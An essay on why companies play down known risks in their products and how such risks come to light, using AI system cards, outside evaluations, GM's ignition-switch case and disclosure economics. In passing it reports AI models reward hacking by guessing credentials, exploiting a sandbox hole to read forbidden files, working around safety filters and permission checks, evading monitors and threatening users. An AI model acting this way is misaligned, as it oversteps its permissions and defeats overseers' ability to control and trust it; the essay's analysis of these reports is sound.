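# Why companies play down known risks in AI products, and how such harms have come to light after release

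## What AI developers know about their products, and when that counts as knowing of a risk

The maker of a product usually learns about its dangers before buyers do, because it runs the tests, keeps the results and reads the complaints. Some makers have used this early knowledge to fix the product, but others have played the danger down, and the tobacco and asbestos industries are the standard examples. In artificial intelligence, a few companies, known as frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose models and sell access to them, mostly as chatbots and as agents (programs that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision). When one of these products causes harm, people soon ask what the company knew. That is hard to answer, partly because "the company knew" can mean several things.

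### One model, from training to use

Claude Fable 5.1 is a convenient product to follow because Anthropic, its American developer, published a system card of more than 200 pages when it released the model on September 1, 2026. A system card is a developer's own account of how it tested a model and what it found. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) also covers Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards for vetted customers. The evidence comes from the company itself, though the card is quite frank in places.

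A model first learns to predict text by training on an enormous amount of it. The developer then shapes its behaviour, in part by setting it practice tasks and rewarding success. During this second stage for one Anthropic model, some tasks that involved operating a computer had a flaw that rewarded the model for guessing login credentials, and it began guessing them in other computer tasks too. Anthropic's staff investigated, checked every task of that type and dropped the faulty ones from later training runs, which presumably helps later models more than this one. Nobody outside the company could see the problem until Anthropic published it.

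The people inside a developer who see how its models behave include those hired to try out the models and rate the answers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, roughly 50,000 people had access through Anthropic's human-feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026, and they generated about 133 million exchanges while the filters against bioweapons help were not running on that traffic. Many people can therefore see a model misbehave, but each sees only a small part of what it does.

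Anthropic ran most of its evaluations in-house. In one, a simulated user (another Claude model following a script by Anthropic's policy experts) talks about suicide or self-harm over many turns. Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately throughout in 60% of these conversations (±14 percentage points) when tested through the bare programming interface, and in 94% on Anthropic's consumer website, where the company adds standing instructions. Both tests left out some further safeguards that Anthropic applies in live use. Anthropic published both figures. Quoting only the 94% would have been truthful, but it would have left out the figure that a start-up building a counselling app on the bare interface would need.

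Another internal test measured how well the model could run an online influence campaign. A version without refusal training scored within the range Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as "inconclusive" because the test seemed so easy that strong models would score alike, and because the targets were simulated people.

Outside testers see less than the developer does, and they work under conditions the developer sets. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, checked how far the model could speed up AI research. It relied mainly on scores from 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff, all supplied by Anthropic. METR also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved it. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier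 and colleagues (2025) describe this as the general state of the field, with safety checks left to the companies or to evaluators they contract.

Outside testers still find problems that developers miss. One testing partner noticed the model exploiting a hole in its sandbox, the sealed-off environment in which a test runs, to read files it was not supposed to reach. The partner then found that the previous public model, Fable 5, had used the same hole. Anthropic rated the incident as low in severity, and acknowledged that external evaluators had caught this and other recent incidents that its internal evaluations had missed. Testers with no special arrangement have a harder time. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes how several independent groups could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because its safeguards against misuse led it to refuse some of their test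 prompts or pass them to a weaker model.

Anthropic then decides whether to release the model. It considers the outside testers' findings, but only its own staff see all the evidence. Buyers get the system card, in which Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from a misaligned model (one that pursues aims its makers did not intend) as "low", up from "very low" earlier. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its GPT-6 Astra model disclosed that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and that the model could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers pushed it to. These disclosures show that developers don't always hide bad results.

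Readers of a system card cannot check what the company left out. Anthropic tried to address this by giving an older Claude model access to many of its internal chat channels and asking whether the draft card misrepresented or omitted the staff's concerns about alignment. The instructions made an exception for competitively sensitive information. But Anthropic built the reviewer, wrote its instructions and chose what it could read.

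Developers keep getting evidence of risks once people use a product. Anthropic monitors use by its own staff, and in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs it caught the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks, or starting helper programs with those checks switched off. OpenAI runs a similar system on all outside use of Astra that involves tools. With logs on this scale, a company can hold evidence that nobody has read. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers a January break-in that the company found only months later, in a set of transcripts that its first scan had missed.

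### Who knows, and who pays

Economists use the term "information asymmetry" when a seller knows more about a product than the buyer does. For example, the owner of a used car may know that the gearbox slips on cold mornings, which a buyer would not learn from a ten-minute test drive in July.

A quick check may not settle how risky an AI system is. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares that with the private version of the same report. There, Anthropic put its central estimate just under two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The public statement was not false, but it was much firmer than the private one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's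 Risk Report* (2026), which drew on the private version, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk was low but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

METR could publish that conclusion, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other AI developers go faster. That reason is respectable but also convenient for Anthropic, and an outsider cannot tell how much the redactions reflect concern about other developers and how much they reflect convenience. Redaction varies between reviews. Anthropic could have vetoed Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's (2026) *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* altogether, but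 it redacted nothing. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and METR stated that, apart from the cases it flagged, no redaction mattered to its conclusions.

An externality is a cost that falls on people other than the company and its customers. Suppose a fraudster pays for a chatbot and uses it to write convincing letters that appear to come from a bank, and a pensioner loses her savings as a result. She had no part in the sale of the chatbot. Better information for customers would not have protected her, because the customer was the fraudster, who already knew what the product could do.

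### Degrees of knowing

A *known risk* is a possible harm for which people inside the company hold evidence, whether or not its leaders have acted on it. This definition is deliberately broad, so a risk can be known even if the harm is uncertain, nobody has a bad motive, and the chief executive has not heard of it. Every serious developer knows of dozens of risks, and knowing of one is not wrongdoing in itself. A company *minimises* a known risk when it makes the risk look smaller than its own evidence supports, by any means from silence to false statements.

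The plainest form is actual knowledge. A particular person has read the test result and understood it, and there is usually an email.

It is harder to say whether a company knew of a risk when each employee knew only part of it and nobody had put the parts together. American courts have occasionally treated the combined knowledge of separate employees as the company's own. Covington's *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (2026), a law firm's account, traces this "collective knowledge" doctrine to a 1987 appeals ruling against the Bank of New England, in a case about unreported cash withdrawals. The trial judge had told the jury that the bank knew of its reporting duty if the sum of what separate employees knew amounted to knowledge of it. Courts have used the doctrine only sporadically since. In 2007 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, submitted a brief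 in *Teamsters Local 445 Freight Division Pension Fund v. Dynex Capital Inc* urging another appeals court to reject the doctrine and to hold that a company cannot be liable under securities law where no single employee could be. The court declined to accept the brief.

The objection has some force, because any large firm's files, read together and with hindsight, will imply many things that nobody there ever thought. *Getting Comfortable with Collective Knowledge* frames the question as how many of those inferences to attribute to the company, and stresses how the answer affects its incentive to gather information. A firm gains by keeping its departments from sharing information if courts attribute none of the inferences to it, but may prefer to write less down if they attribute all of them. An AI developer with tens of thousands of contractors and hundreds of millions of logged sessions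 faces this problem.

A company may also fail to know something it should have known. In *Functional Corporate Knowledge*, Diamantis distinguishes corporations that know something from those that were merely negligent in handling information. In the classic example of negligence, an American court in 1932 found a tugboat owner at fault for lost cargo because the boat had no working radio receiver. Most tugs had none either, but a receiver cost little compared with the cargo. Kierans and colleagues conclude that an AI developer likewise cannot excuse itself by pointing out that its rivals skip the same test. Information in an unread log also counts as something the company should have known, at least until somebody reads it.

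Wilful blindness means avoiding knowledge because having it could make one liable. Some lawyers have tried to extend the term to cases where knowledge is scattered among a company's employees. *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm* explains that this does not work because the employees in those cases do have the knowledge, and the company just hasn't put it together. *Strategic ignorance* is a broader term for any choice not to study a risk in order to avoid having evidence of it, including choices that no criminal court would take up. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found a "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge even though procedures were formally correct.

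Sometimes people really do not know what the evidence shows. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly unsure how to put it together. A failed test can also mislead. In Anthropic's harmful-request tests, Fable 5.1 declined to name a drug dose and then explained how to inject more safely. Graders marked such answers as failures under a standard that Anthropic had deliberately made strict, although many of the answers discouraged drug use.

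### A tester, a manager and a launch date

Suppose a company is about to release a chatbot for students. A tester runs 200 long conversations with simulated students, and in 14 of them the chatbot talks a lonely student out of phoning a friend. She writes up the result. Her manager calls it inconclusive because the students weren't real and 14 is a small number, and the company releases the chatbot.

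The company knew of the risk once the tester understood her result. The manager may well be right about how serious the risk is, but his verdict does not change what she found in the 14 conversations. Whether the company also minimised the risk depends on what it told people. It would be minimising the risk if it said "Our testing found no sign of unhealthy dependence", but not if it said "We saw this in 14 of 200 simulated conversations and do not think it settles anything".

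Small changes to the story move it from one category to another. If the tester saw 14 bad conversations while the support desk had a folder of complaints from parents in the trial group, the knowledge was scattered. If nobody had tested long conversations, though the test would have taken only an afternoon, the company should have known. If the tester offered to repeat the study with real volunteers and the manager refused because he didn't want the answer in writing, that is wilful blindness, and he was being dishonest when he called the results "inconclusive".

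What the manager did next helps show whether he was truly unsure, because someone who is unsure about a harm that matters normally wants another test. It also helps to ask whether he would have dismissed the same study if it had found no harm.

Anthropic's manipulation result partly fits this pattern. The score was worrying, Anthropic called the result inconclusive, and the release went ahead. The difference is that Anthropic published where the score fell and why it discounted the test, so anyone can disagree. A sceptic may still wonder whether Anthropic would have doubted the test as much if the score had been low.

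### Ethical concerns and safety defects

When a model reads files outside its sandbox, the company and its critics agree that it should not have, though they may disagree about how bad it was. This is a safety defect because the product failed to meet a standard that both sides accept.

For bias, manipulation, dependence and loss of privacy, the standard for what counts as harm is itself in dispute. A man who talks to a chatbot for three hours every evening may be dependent on it, or he may be less lonely than he was last year, and the developer's sales team will read the same usage figure as proof that people love the product. There is no agreed line between persuasion and manipulation. Cause is also hard to establish, because these harms tend to build up slowly across many people whose lives are subject to many other influences. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, note that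 when harm emerges from the way AI interacts with society, responsibility is spread across so many actors that ordinary accountability stops working. A company can therefore call an ethical concern a matter of opinion without saying anything plainly untrue.

The line between a known risk and a matter of opinion can change. Anthropic's experts counted it as progress that Fable 5.1 was less likely than its predecessor to suggest substitutes for self-harm, such as holding ice cubes. Clinicians disagree about those methods, so the older model's advice was either a fault or one side of a medical argument. Sometimes the company draws the line itself. Once Anthropic had written down a threshold for harmful manipulation, a score in that range was no longer just an opinion, and the argument shifted to whether the test was any good. An ethical concern can be a known risk like any other, though it is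 much easier to explain away.

### The argument for outside rules

Many people who want AI companies to face stricter duties rely on some version of the following argument.

1. The developer knows first. It trains the model, runs most of the tests and holds the logs. This is a strong tendency and no more than that, as the partner who spotted the sandbox hole could confirm.
2. Silence pays. A developer that publishes a fault may lose customers and hand material to people who want to sue it, while part of the cost of saying nothing falls on strangers. Grey and Segerie describe companies accepting known risks when profits are at stake, and call it indifference.
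3. Rivals and investors raise the reward for silence. A company that stops to investigate can lose its place to one that does not, and the people funding it want growth.
4. Earlier industries behaved this way. Makers of other dangerous products held evidence of harm and kept it from the public. The comparison is only as good as the likeness, and cigarette companies did not publish system cards.
5. So outside rules are needed. This conclusion requires something that the four premises do not supply, namely that rules would get more of the truth out of companies than they now volunteer. A law that punishes a developer for what is in its files might instead teach it to keep thinner files.

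## The ways a company can make a known risk look small

Keeping fewer records is only one way to make a known risk look smaller. *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* (Ezell and Bucknall, 2025) draws on the history of the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries to sort the methods into four kinds. A company can influence what researchers study, control who sees the results, shape how far people trust the evidence, or avoid acknowledging that there is a risk. These kinds overlap, and the case of one General Motors ignition switch involves at least two of them.

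### Choosing what to study

A company can shape the evidence about a risk by influencing the research that produces it. It can choose the question or the method, or pay outside scientists whose interests happen to suit it, all without anyone faking a result. Coca-Cola, for example, has funded a lot of research into the link between inactivity and obesity. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, call this "industrial distraction" because the research can be sound, even important, and still draw attention away from sugar.

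The scientists need not be dishonest either. Suppose ten people study obesity and two of them sincerely think exercise matters more than diet. If a soda company funds those two without interfering in their work, they can publish more, win promotion and train students. After fifteen years, more of the field shares their view.

A company's choice of method can make a risk look small just as effectively. Researchers at Twitter (now X) found that fact-checking notes written by users meaningfully slowed the spread of misleading posts, but they measured sharing only after a note had appeared. Most of the sharing had happened before that point. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite later work that accounted for this delay and detected no effect.

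In AI, much of the worry has been about who funds ethics research. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) used published CVs and web pages to check which tenure-track academics in the computer science departments at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley had received money from any of 14 large technology companies. Forty-nine of these academics had published at least one paper on the ethics of AI since 2015, and 33 of them gave enough information to determine whether they had received such money. Nineteen of the 33 (58%) had received a grant or award directly from one of the companies. Counting student funding and past employment, including internships, raised the figure to 32 (97%).

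In *Smokescreen*, Hiscott (2025) repeats the 97% figure as a sign of how far industry could skew the evidence, but the figure is weaker evidence than it sounds. It counts an internship ten years ago the same as a current grant. Among AI researchers of all kinds at the four universities, 48 of the 83 with known funding had received money directly, again 58%. So the companies fund AI research in general at these universities, and the data do not show them singling out ethicists.

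Abdalla and Abdalla argue that funding skews research whatever the funder intends, because an academic who needs a grant will tend to ask questions the funder likes. They do not claim that the companies meant to influence anyone, and they point out that we know what tobacco firms intended only because lawsuits made the documents public. Their argument is plausible, but their survey doesn't test it, because they did not compare what funded and unfunded academics wrote.

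In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) measured what company researchers work on. They gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They searched the titles and abstracts for words related to high-risk subjects such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. About 4% of the company papers matched, compared with 6% of the academic ones.

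The gap between company and academic research varies widely by subject. After dividing the credit for joint papers, Strauss and colleagues counted 8 company papers on misinformation and 53 academic ones. Only 6 company papers covered behavioural risks such as persuasion and sycophancy (a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear), and none covered addiction or people forming relationships with chatbots. But companies produced 24 papers on factual and coding errors, compared with 28 academic ones, despite publishing fewer than half as many papers overall. This is roughly what one would expect if companies study the faults that paying customers complain about.

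But the academics, who had no product to sell, neglected most of the same subjects. Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and a school of thought that prioritizes catastrophic risks from the models themselves. A researcher who believes AI could kill everyone will not spend the year on chatbot addiction, even without commercial pressure. The count also leaves out system cards, where Anthropic reported its test of online influence campaigns.

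### Deciding who sees the results

Ezell and Bucknall's second kind of practice covers sharing both inside and outside a company, and the General Motors case shows why internal sharing matters. GM hired the lawyer Anton Valukas to find out why it had taken so long to recall the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small cars. His team interviewed more than 230 witnesses and collected over 41 million documents. The account below comes from his summary for the US Senate, *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* (2014), and gives the findings of an investigator paid by GM, not a court.

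A single engineer at GM approved an ignition switch that fell far below the company's own specification. The key could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving, which cut the engine, power steering and power brakes and stopped the airbags from opening in a crash. GM's engineers knew about the stalls from the start but did not consider them a safety issue, and those who investigated in 2004 and 2005 did not understand that the switch could also disable the airbags. Several committees therefore debated whether a repair was worth the money.

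In 2006 the same engineer approved a stronger switch without changing the part number. Investigators later saw that accident figures differed sharply between cars built before and after the 2008 model year, but they could not explain why, because the switches had the same part number. When they asked the engineer, he said he had never changed the switch. GM's staff did not understand the difference until 2013, when an expert working for a plaintiff's lawyer took the switches apart and compared them.

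For years, the knowledge was scattered. One man knew about the switch, many people knew about the stalls, and others were collecting reports of airbags that had failed. Some of the information they needed was in GM's databases. Friedman (2014), in *GM Consent Order Press Conference*, adds that a supplier had sent GM a report in 2009 with a diagram that made the link to the airbags clear. In 2014, Friedman was acting head of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American car safety regulator.

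The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Attorney of the Southern District of New York Announces Criminal Charges* (2015) describes an agreement in which GM admitted that it had failed to disclose the defect to NHTSA and had misled consumers. By the spring of 2012, investigators and certain supervisors and lawyers knew that the switch could disable the airbags, so scattered knowledge does not excuse the delay that followed. Staff kept the inquiry "offline", outside the normal recall process, and GM told the regulator and the public about 20 months later. GM agreed to pay $900 million, and by 2015 it had acknowledged 15 deaths.

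Some critics think Valukas was too lenient even about the earlier years. The Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Letter to GM Investigator Anton Valukas* (2014) accuses him of omitting material that showed GM's top managers treating stalls as a safety defect. The consumer group's *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* points to 2,004 claims of death or injury in the recalled cars, which GM had reported to NHTSA. Those claims may not all have involved the switch. But if the group is right about the managers, the knowledge did reach people who could have acted on it but didn't.

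A much milder AI example is Bing Chat, which Microsoft launched in February 2023. Users found that it sometimes became aggressive and threatened them, and Microsoft patched the problem. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) complain that Microsoft never published a report on the technical and institutional choices behind the behaviour. They attribute this to public relations, though that is their guess. Unlike GM's fault, this one was visible to anyone, but other developers could not learn from Microsoft what had caused it.

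### Making the evidence look weak

A company can also admit that evidence exists but argue that it is too early to rely on it. It usually does this by asking for more proof, as tobacco firms did for decades. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later called a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay" (quoted in Hiscott). Opponents of action on climate change used the same approach. In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer wrote that the science was "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time".

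Casper and colleagues place Singer's words beside a 2024 letter from members of the US Congress opposing a California AI bill, and invite readers to guess which is which. The comparison is a poor argument, because sometimes the evidence really is thin. Their better argument is that the companies hold the data that would show harm, so critics cannot prove it. Legislators then decline to act without proof, so nobody makes the companies release the data.

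This suggests that we can tell delay from caution by asking whether the people calling for more evidence support the measures that would produce it. Casper and colleagues criticise a 2024 article by 17 researchers, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, which called for strong evidence before highly committal rules. Five of the 17, including Meta's vice president of AI research, had company ties that the article did not declare. A later note says only that several authors have unlisted affiliations. Such incomplete disclosure is bad practice, but the article also called for incident reporting, evaluations and monitoring, so it does fairly well on this test. Casper and colleagues object that it gave regulators no particular role in these measures.

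AI executives often warn that their technology could end humanity, rather than casting doubt on its dangers. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026) contrasts this with a court case over addictive design, in which experts for Meta and YouTube argued that the evidence against those products was too weak. Hiscott mentions a cynical reading, that executives stress the danger so that regulators will turn to them for guidance. Many executives probably believe their warnings. Whatever the motive, a company can publicise one risk while saying little about another, so whether it minimises risk has to be judged one risk at a time.

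### Not saying the word

Avoiding acknowledgement means not recording, or not admitting, that a finding is a risk. In a 2008 presentation on how to write about possible safety problems, GM told staff to avoid words such as "deathtrap", "widowmaker" and "rolling sarcophagus", CNNMoney (2014) reported. Some of the advice was reasonable, such as describing exactly how the windscreen wipers had failed, and for how many seconds at a time, instead of writing "unbelievable engineering screw-up".

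According to Friedman, though, the training also discouraged "defect", "dangerous" and "safety related", which have legal consequences. NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2014) explains that a carmaker must notify the regulator within five working days of determining that a defect is related to safety. Staff who avoid those words will find it harder to make that determination, and the five days may never start. One slide, quoted in Fox Business' *GM to engineers*, told staff to imagine their words in a major newspaper, so GM was clearly also thinking about publicity. The Vindicator's *Valukas' GM faulty ignition switch report released* describes the "GM nod", in which everyone at a meeting agreed to a plan and then did nothing.

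GM told reporters that its culture had changed. In the consent order, it admitted notifying NHTSA late, paid a $35 million penalty and agreed to disavow some of the statements in the training. It also agreed to stop delaying recall meetings while it looked for the precise cause of a defect.

Google seems to have done something similar with research papers. Abdalla and Abdalla cite leaked documents in which the company told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" and required them to consult its policy and public relations teams on certain topics. A change of tone can mislead a reader who looks only at the summary, even if every number in the paper stays the same. *Unmitigated?* (2026) found that most of the world's largest companies do not publicly acknowledge any AI risks at all, so outsiders cannot tell a company that manages its risks quietly from one that ignores them.

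### Lying, honest disagreement and legitimate secrets

A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false when making it. Companies sometimes lie to minimise a risk, but they usually don't need to, because they can stay silent or cite a well-chosen true figure. GM's case shows how hard it can be to tell whether a statement was a lie. In June 2005 the company said publicly that the switch posed no safety concern. If Valukas is right, its engineers believed this, so the statement was a mistake rather than a lie. By the spring of 2012 GM knew the statement was wrong but did not correct it, which minimised the risk by silence. Over the following year its dealers also sold used cars with GM certificates stating that the ignition systems met all safety standards. These new statements misled buyers, but whether any one person lied depends on whether the people behind the certificates knew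 what the investigators knew.

Honest disagreement is harder to recognise from outside, but people who disagree honestly should apply the same standard of proof to welcome and unwelcome results. Published statistics sometimes let outsiders check this. Researchers commonly ask how often chance alone would produce a result at least as large as theirs, and they usually want that probability, called p, to be below 0.05. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that Meta's researchers had accepted p below 0.1 when they reported benefits to well-being. Studies of possible harm to the 2020 US election, on which Meta collaborated, used a stricter threshold. One found a 2.6% reduction in votes for Donald Trump among people who had left the platform, with p at 0.015. After a correction, p was 0.076, and the researchers called the result not significant, although it would have passed the 0.1 threshold.

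This case is hard to judge because the correction was legitimate. A study that looks at many outcomes will find some striking ones by chance, and careful researchers adjust for that. Each choice of threshold is defensible on its own. Readers have more reason for suspicion if researchers repeatedly apply the loose threshold to good news and the strict one to bad, but a handful of studies is not enough to establish that pattern.

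Trade secrecy protects a company from rivals who would copy its work, while *concealment* means keeping evidence of a risk from people who would act on it. Withholding a document can do both, so calling it a trade secret does not rule out concealment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that developers sometimes need to limit disclosure to protect trade secrets, and notes that this makes independent study harder. A useful test is whether the company will let an outsider check the risk in confidence. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how an evaluation institute, AVERI, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside a secure enclave, a protected area of computer hardware that kept both the test questions and the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) confidential. Developers can therefore hardly claim that secrecy rules out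 all outside testing, although an enclave gives no access to staff emails or complaints.

Disclosure is harder when the evidence of risk is itself commercially sensitive. Developers use some models internally before selling them, and never sell others. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that publishing these models' benchmark scores would help outsiders track sudden jumps in dangerous abilities. But the same scores would show competitors how far ahead the company was, and no redaction could hide that lead while still revealing the jumps. The company could give the scores to a regulator in confidence, which would keep them from competitors but also from the public.

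Security is the other good reason for withholding information. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) favoured sharing general findings widely and keeping detailed scenarios for trusted technical bodies. Withholding is therefore justified when the company discloses that a weakness exists and how serious it is, and holds back only the details an attacker would need.

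Sometimes a developer has good reason to delay even that. Suppose it discovers that a short phrase switches off its model's filter against bioweapons help, and the repair will take six weeks. Announcing only that such a phrase exists would send thousands of people looking for it. Public silence is defensible here if the developer tells the authorities at once and publishes after the repair. It becomes concealment if the developer tells nobody who could act, and the developer is certainly minimising the risk if it keeps advertising the filter as reliable.

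### The papers that embarrass their publishers

Developers can fairly answer much of this by pointing out that they publish a lot of safety research that makes them look bad. Strauss and colleagues, who criticize the industry's priorities, found that safety and reliability made up 16% of company papers on generative AI and 12% of academic ones. Other researchers cited the safety work of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind far more than that of any of the six universities. Anthropic also published its poor self-harm score on the bare interface, which a company intent on hiding its faults would have withheld.

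The number of papers an industry produces is, by itself, weak evidence of candour. In 1986 the tobacco industry's research council could point to nearly 2,600 papers, but most of its money went to work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. The AI papers are better evidence because many of them deal with faults in the companies' own products. They show that developers do not hide everything they find.

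It is hard to tell from a company's published studies what it has left out. Facebook employees published a study in which hate speech fell after the platform banned several key accounts. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no published Facebook study of a measure that failed, though the company had presumably tried other measures. An outsider cannot tell whether the successful one was the first attempt or the tenth. Similarly, when a developer publishes embarrassing findings, they may be all of the bad news or only the part it was willing to publish. A list of every safety study the company had started, including those it dropped, would help outsiders tell which.

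## Why silence about a risk can pay: the economic argument

Buyers who cannot tell what a developer has left out could assume the worst. If enough of them did, hiding a bad result would gain the developer nothing. This objection needs an answer because the argument for outside rules depends on the claim that developers benefit from silence.

### How silence can give a seller away

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a monopolist selling closed boxes that could hold anything from no apples to 100. The seller knows the number and cannot lie about it, because the buyer can count the apples afterwards, but it can be vague or leave the label blank. A buyer who reads "at least six apples" can conclude that the box holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have earned more by writing seven. By the same reasoning,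 the buyer can conclude that a box with no label is empty. The economist Paul Milgrom published much the same result that year.

Suppose three companies sell counselling chatbots, and each knows from its own tests how safe its product is. A year's use is worth $90 to a buyer if the chatbot is good, $60 if it is middling and $30 if it is poor. Buyers know these values but not which company sells which chatbot.

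1. If all three companies keep quiet, buyers will pay the average, $60.
2. The good company can do better than that, so it publishes its test results and charges $90.
3. Buyers now know that the two silent companies are the middling one and the poor one, and will pay only $45 for either. The middling company therefore publishes too, and charges $60.
4. Only the poor company is still silent, so buyers know what it is and pay $30.

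Economists call this unravelling. The poor company gets $30 whether it publishes or not. If the market for AI products worked this way, a law against lying would be enough, without forcing developers to publish anything.

### Why the unravelling can stop

Buyers can identify the poor company by its silence only because they know it has test results. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, drop that assumption. Suppose three more companies start selling chatbots that they have never tested, which are worth $60 on average. The good and middling companies still publish. The three untested companies and the poor one stay silent, and their chatbots are worth $52.50 on average. The poor company can now charge $52.50 for a product worth $30, because buyers cannot distinguish it from the untested companies. Each untested company gets $7.50 less than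 its chatbot is worth on average, because buyers suspect it of hiding bad results.

How far this argument applies to AI depends on the risk. Frontier developers routinely publish system cards, so a card with no section on bioweapons would look odd. But few customers would notice if a card didn't mention a test for whether a chatbot talks lonely students out of phoning their friends, because they don't know whether anyone ran one.

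Grossman also assumes that buyers can check the seller's claims with almost no effort or expense. They can do this with a diamond's weight, but not with a doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world", because explaining the evidence might take four years of medical school. The claim that an AI product is "safe for teenagers" is much closer to the doctor's. Even METR's professional evaluators were unsure how to interpret much of the evidence Anthropic showed them.

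When quality is too hard to describe, a seller can offer a warranty instead. A carmaker cannot easily prove that its cars are well built, but it can promise to pay if one breaks down, and buyers will distrust a carmaker that won't. Grossman's proof requires that the chance of a breakdown depend only on the quality of the product. The chance that a chatbot does harm also depends on who uses it and what they ask, so a developer with a good product might still refuse to make that kind of promise.

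Buyers must also have thought of a danger to be suspicious of a company's silence about it. *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness* (Li, Peitz and Zhao, 2014) models a monopolist that sells to a mix of people who know the product might have a bad effect and people who have never thought of this. The larger the second group, the less likely the company is to disclose the effect. A parent who has never heard of anyone becoming dependent on a chatbot will not take a company's silence about it as a sign of risk, and a warning would alert the parent to the possibility.

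People may not be suspicious enough even when they know that someone is withholding information. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this with a simple game in which senders chose whether to pass private information on to receivers. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, whereas unravelling would have led them to reveal nearly everything. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence. The senders seem to have anticipated this, since how much they withheld was strongly related to what they expected receivers to do, and their expectations were accurate on average.

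The receivers made this mistake when they did not get repeated feedback, so people may learn to distrust silence if they keep finding out what was withheld. A hospital that buys software every year and can ask for test results before signing might learn this. A family with one chatbot subscription is unlikely to, because it never finds out what the company's tests showed.

The last difficulty would remain even if every buyer reasoned perfectly. Unravelling puts pressure on a seller only by lowering what buyers will pay, so it works only for faults that buyers mind. A chatbot's ability to forge letters from a bank will not lower the price a fraudster is willing to pay for it.

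### When silence is cheaper than disclosure

Since unravelling can fail, a company that has found a risk may have a real choice about whether to disclose it. If it cares only about money, it will keep quiet when

q × L / (1 + r)^T < D

Here q is the chance that the truth comes out anyway, L is what the company would then pay, T is the number of years before it pays, and r is its discount rate, or how much less it values money that comes later. D is the cost of disclosing now, including repairs, refunds and customers who leave for a rival. The left side is the expected cost of silence in today's money.

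Suppose the maker of the student chatbot, now a large company, could withdraw and repair it for $60m. If the company keeps quiet, it has a 50% chance of facing $400m in claims ten years from now. The expected claims are $200m, which at a discount rate of 10% a year is equivalent to about $77m today, so disclosure is about $17m cheaper.

Now suppose a court could take only $200m from the company. The claims are still worth $400m, but the company can lose at most $200m, so silence costs it about $39m. That is $21m less than before, although the chatbot is just as dangerous.

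I have invented these figures—

and the formula leaves a good deal out.

The calculation leaves out money that a company may still owe, after disclosure, to people it has already hurt. Those claims belong in D and can make it much larger. The calculation also holds L fixed while the company waits. If more students are harmed each year and the bill grows by 10% annually, the growth cancels the discounting, and silence costs the full $200m. A jury may also add punitive damages, which are meant to punish, if it learns that the company knew of the risk. The growing bill and the possible punitive damages both favour disclosure.

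The formula also leaves out two factors that favour silence. The first is that a company can keep quiet this year and decide again next year, which makes waiting attractive whenever the evidence is unclear. The second is that a company's leaders change, whereas the formula treats the company as one person. A chief executive who expects to leave in four years faces the consequences of disclosing a risk now, while a successor will probably face the lawsuits if the company stays silent.

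L includes only what a court could make the company pay, which may be far less than the harm. Someone who never connects an injury with the product does not sue, for example. Silence can therefore be cheaper for the company even when disclosure would be much better for society as a whole.

### Companies that cannot pay

Lawyers call a defendant "judgment proof" if it cannot pay what a court orders. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed how this weakens the incentive to be careful. Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that creates a $100,000 liability the same as one that creates a $30,000 liability, because either would take everything they have. An electricity company with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, and may spend too little on running it safely.

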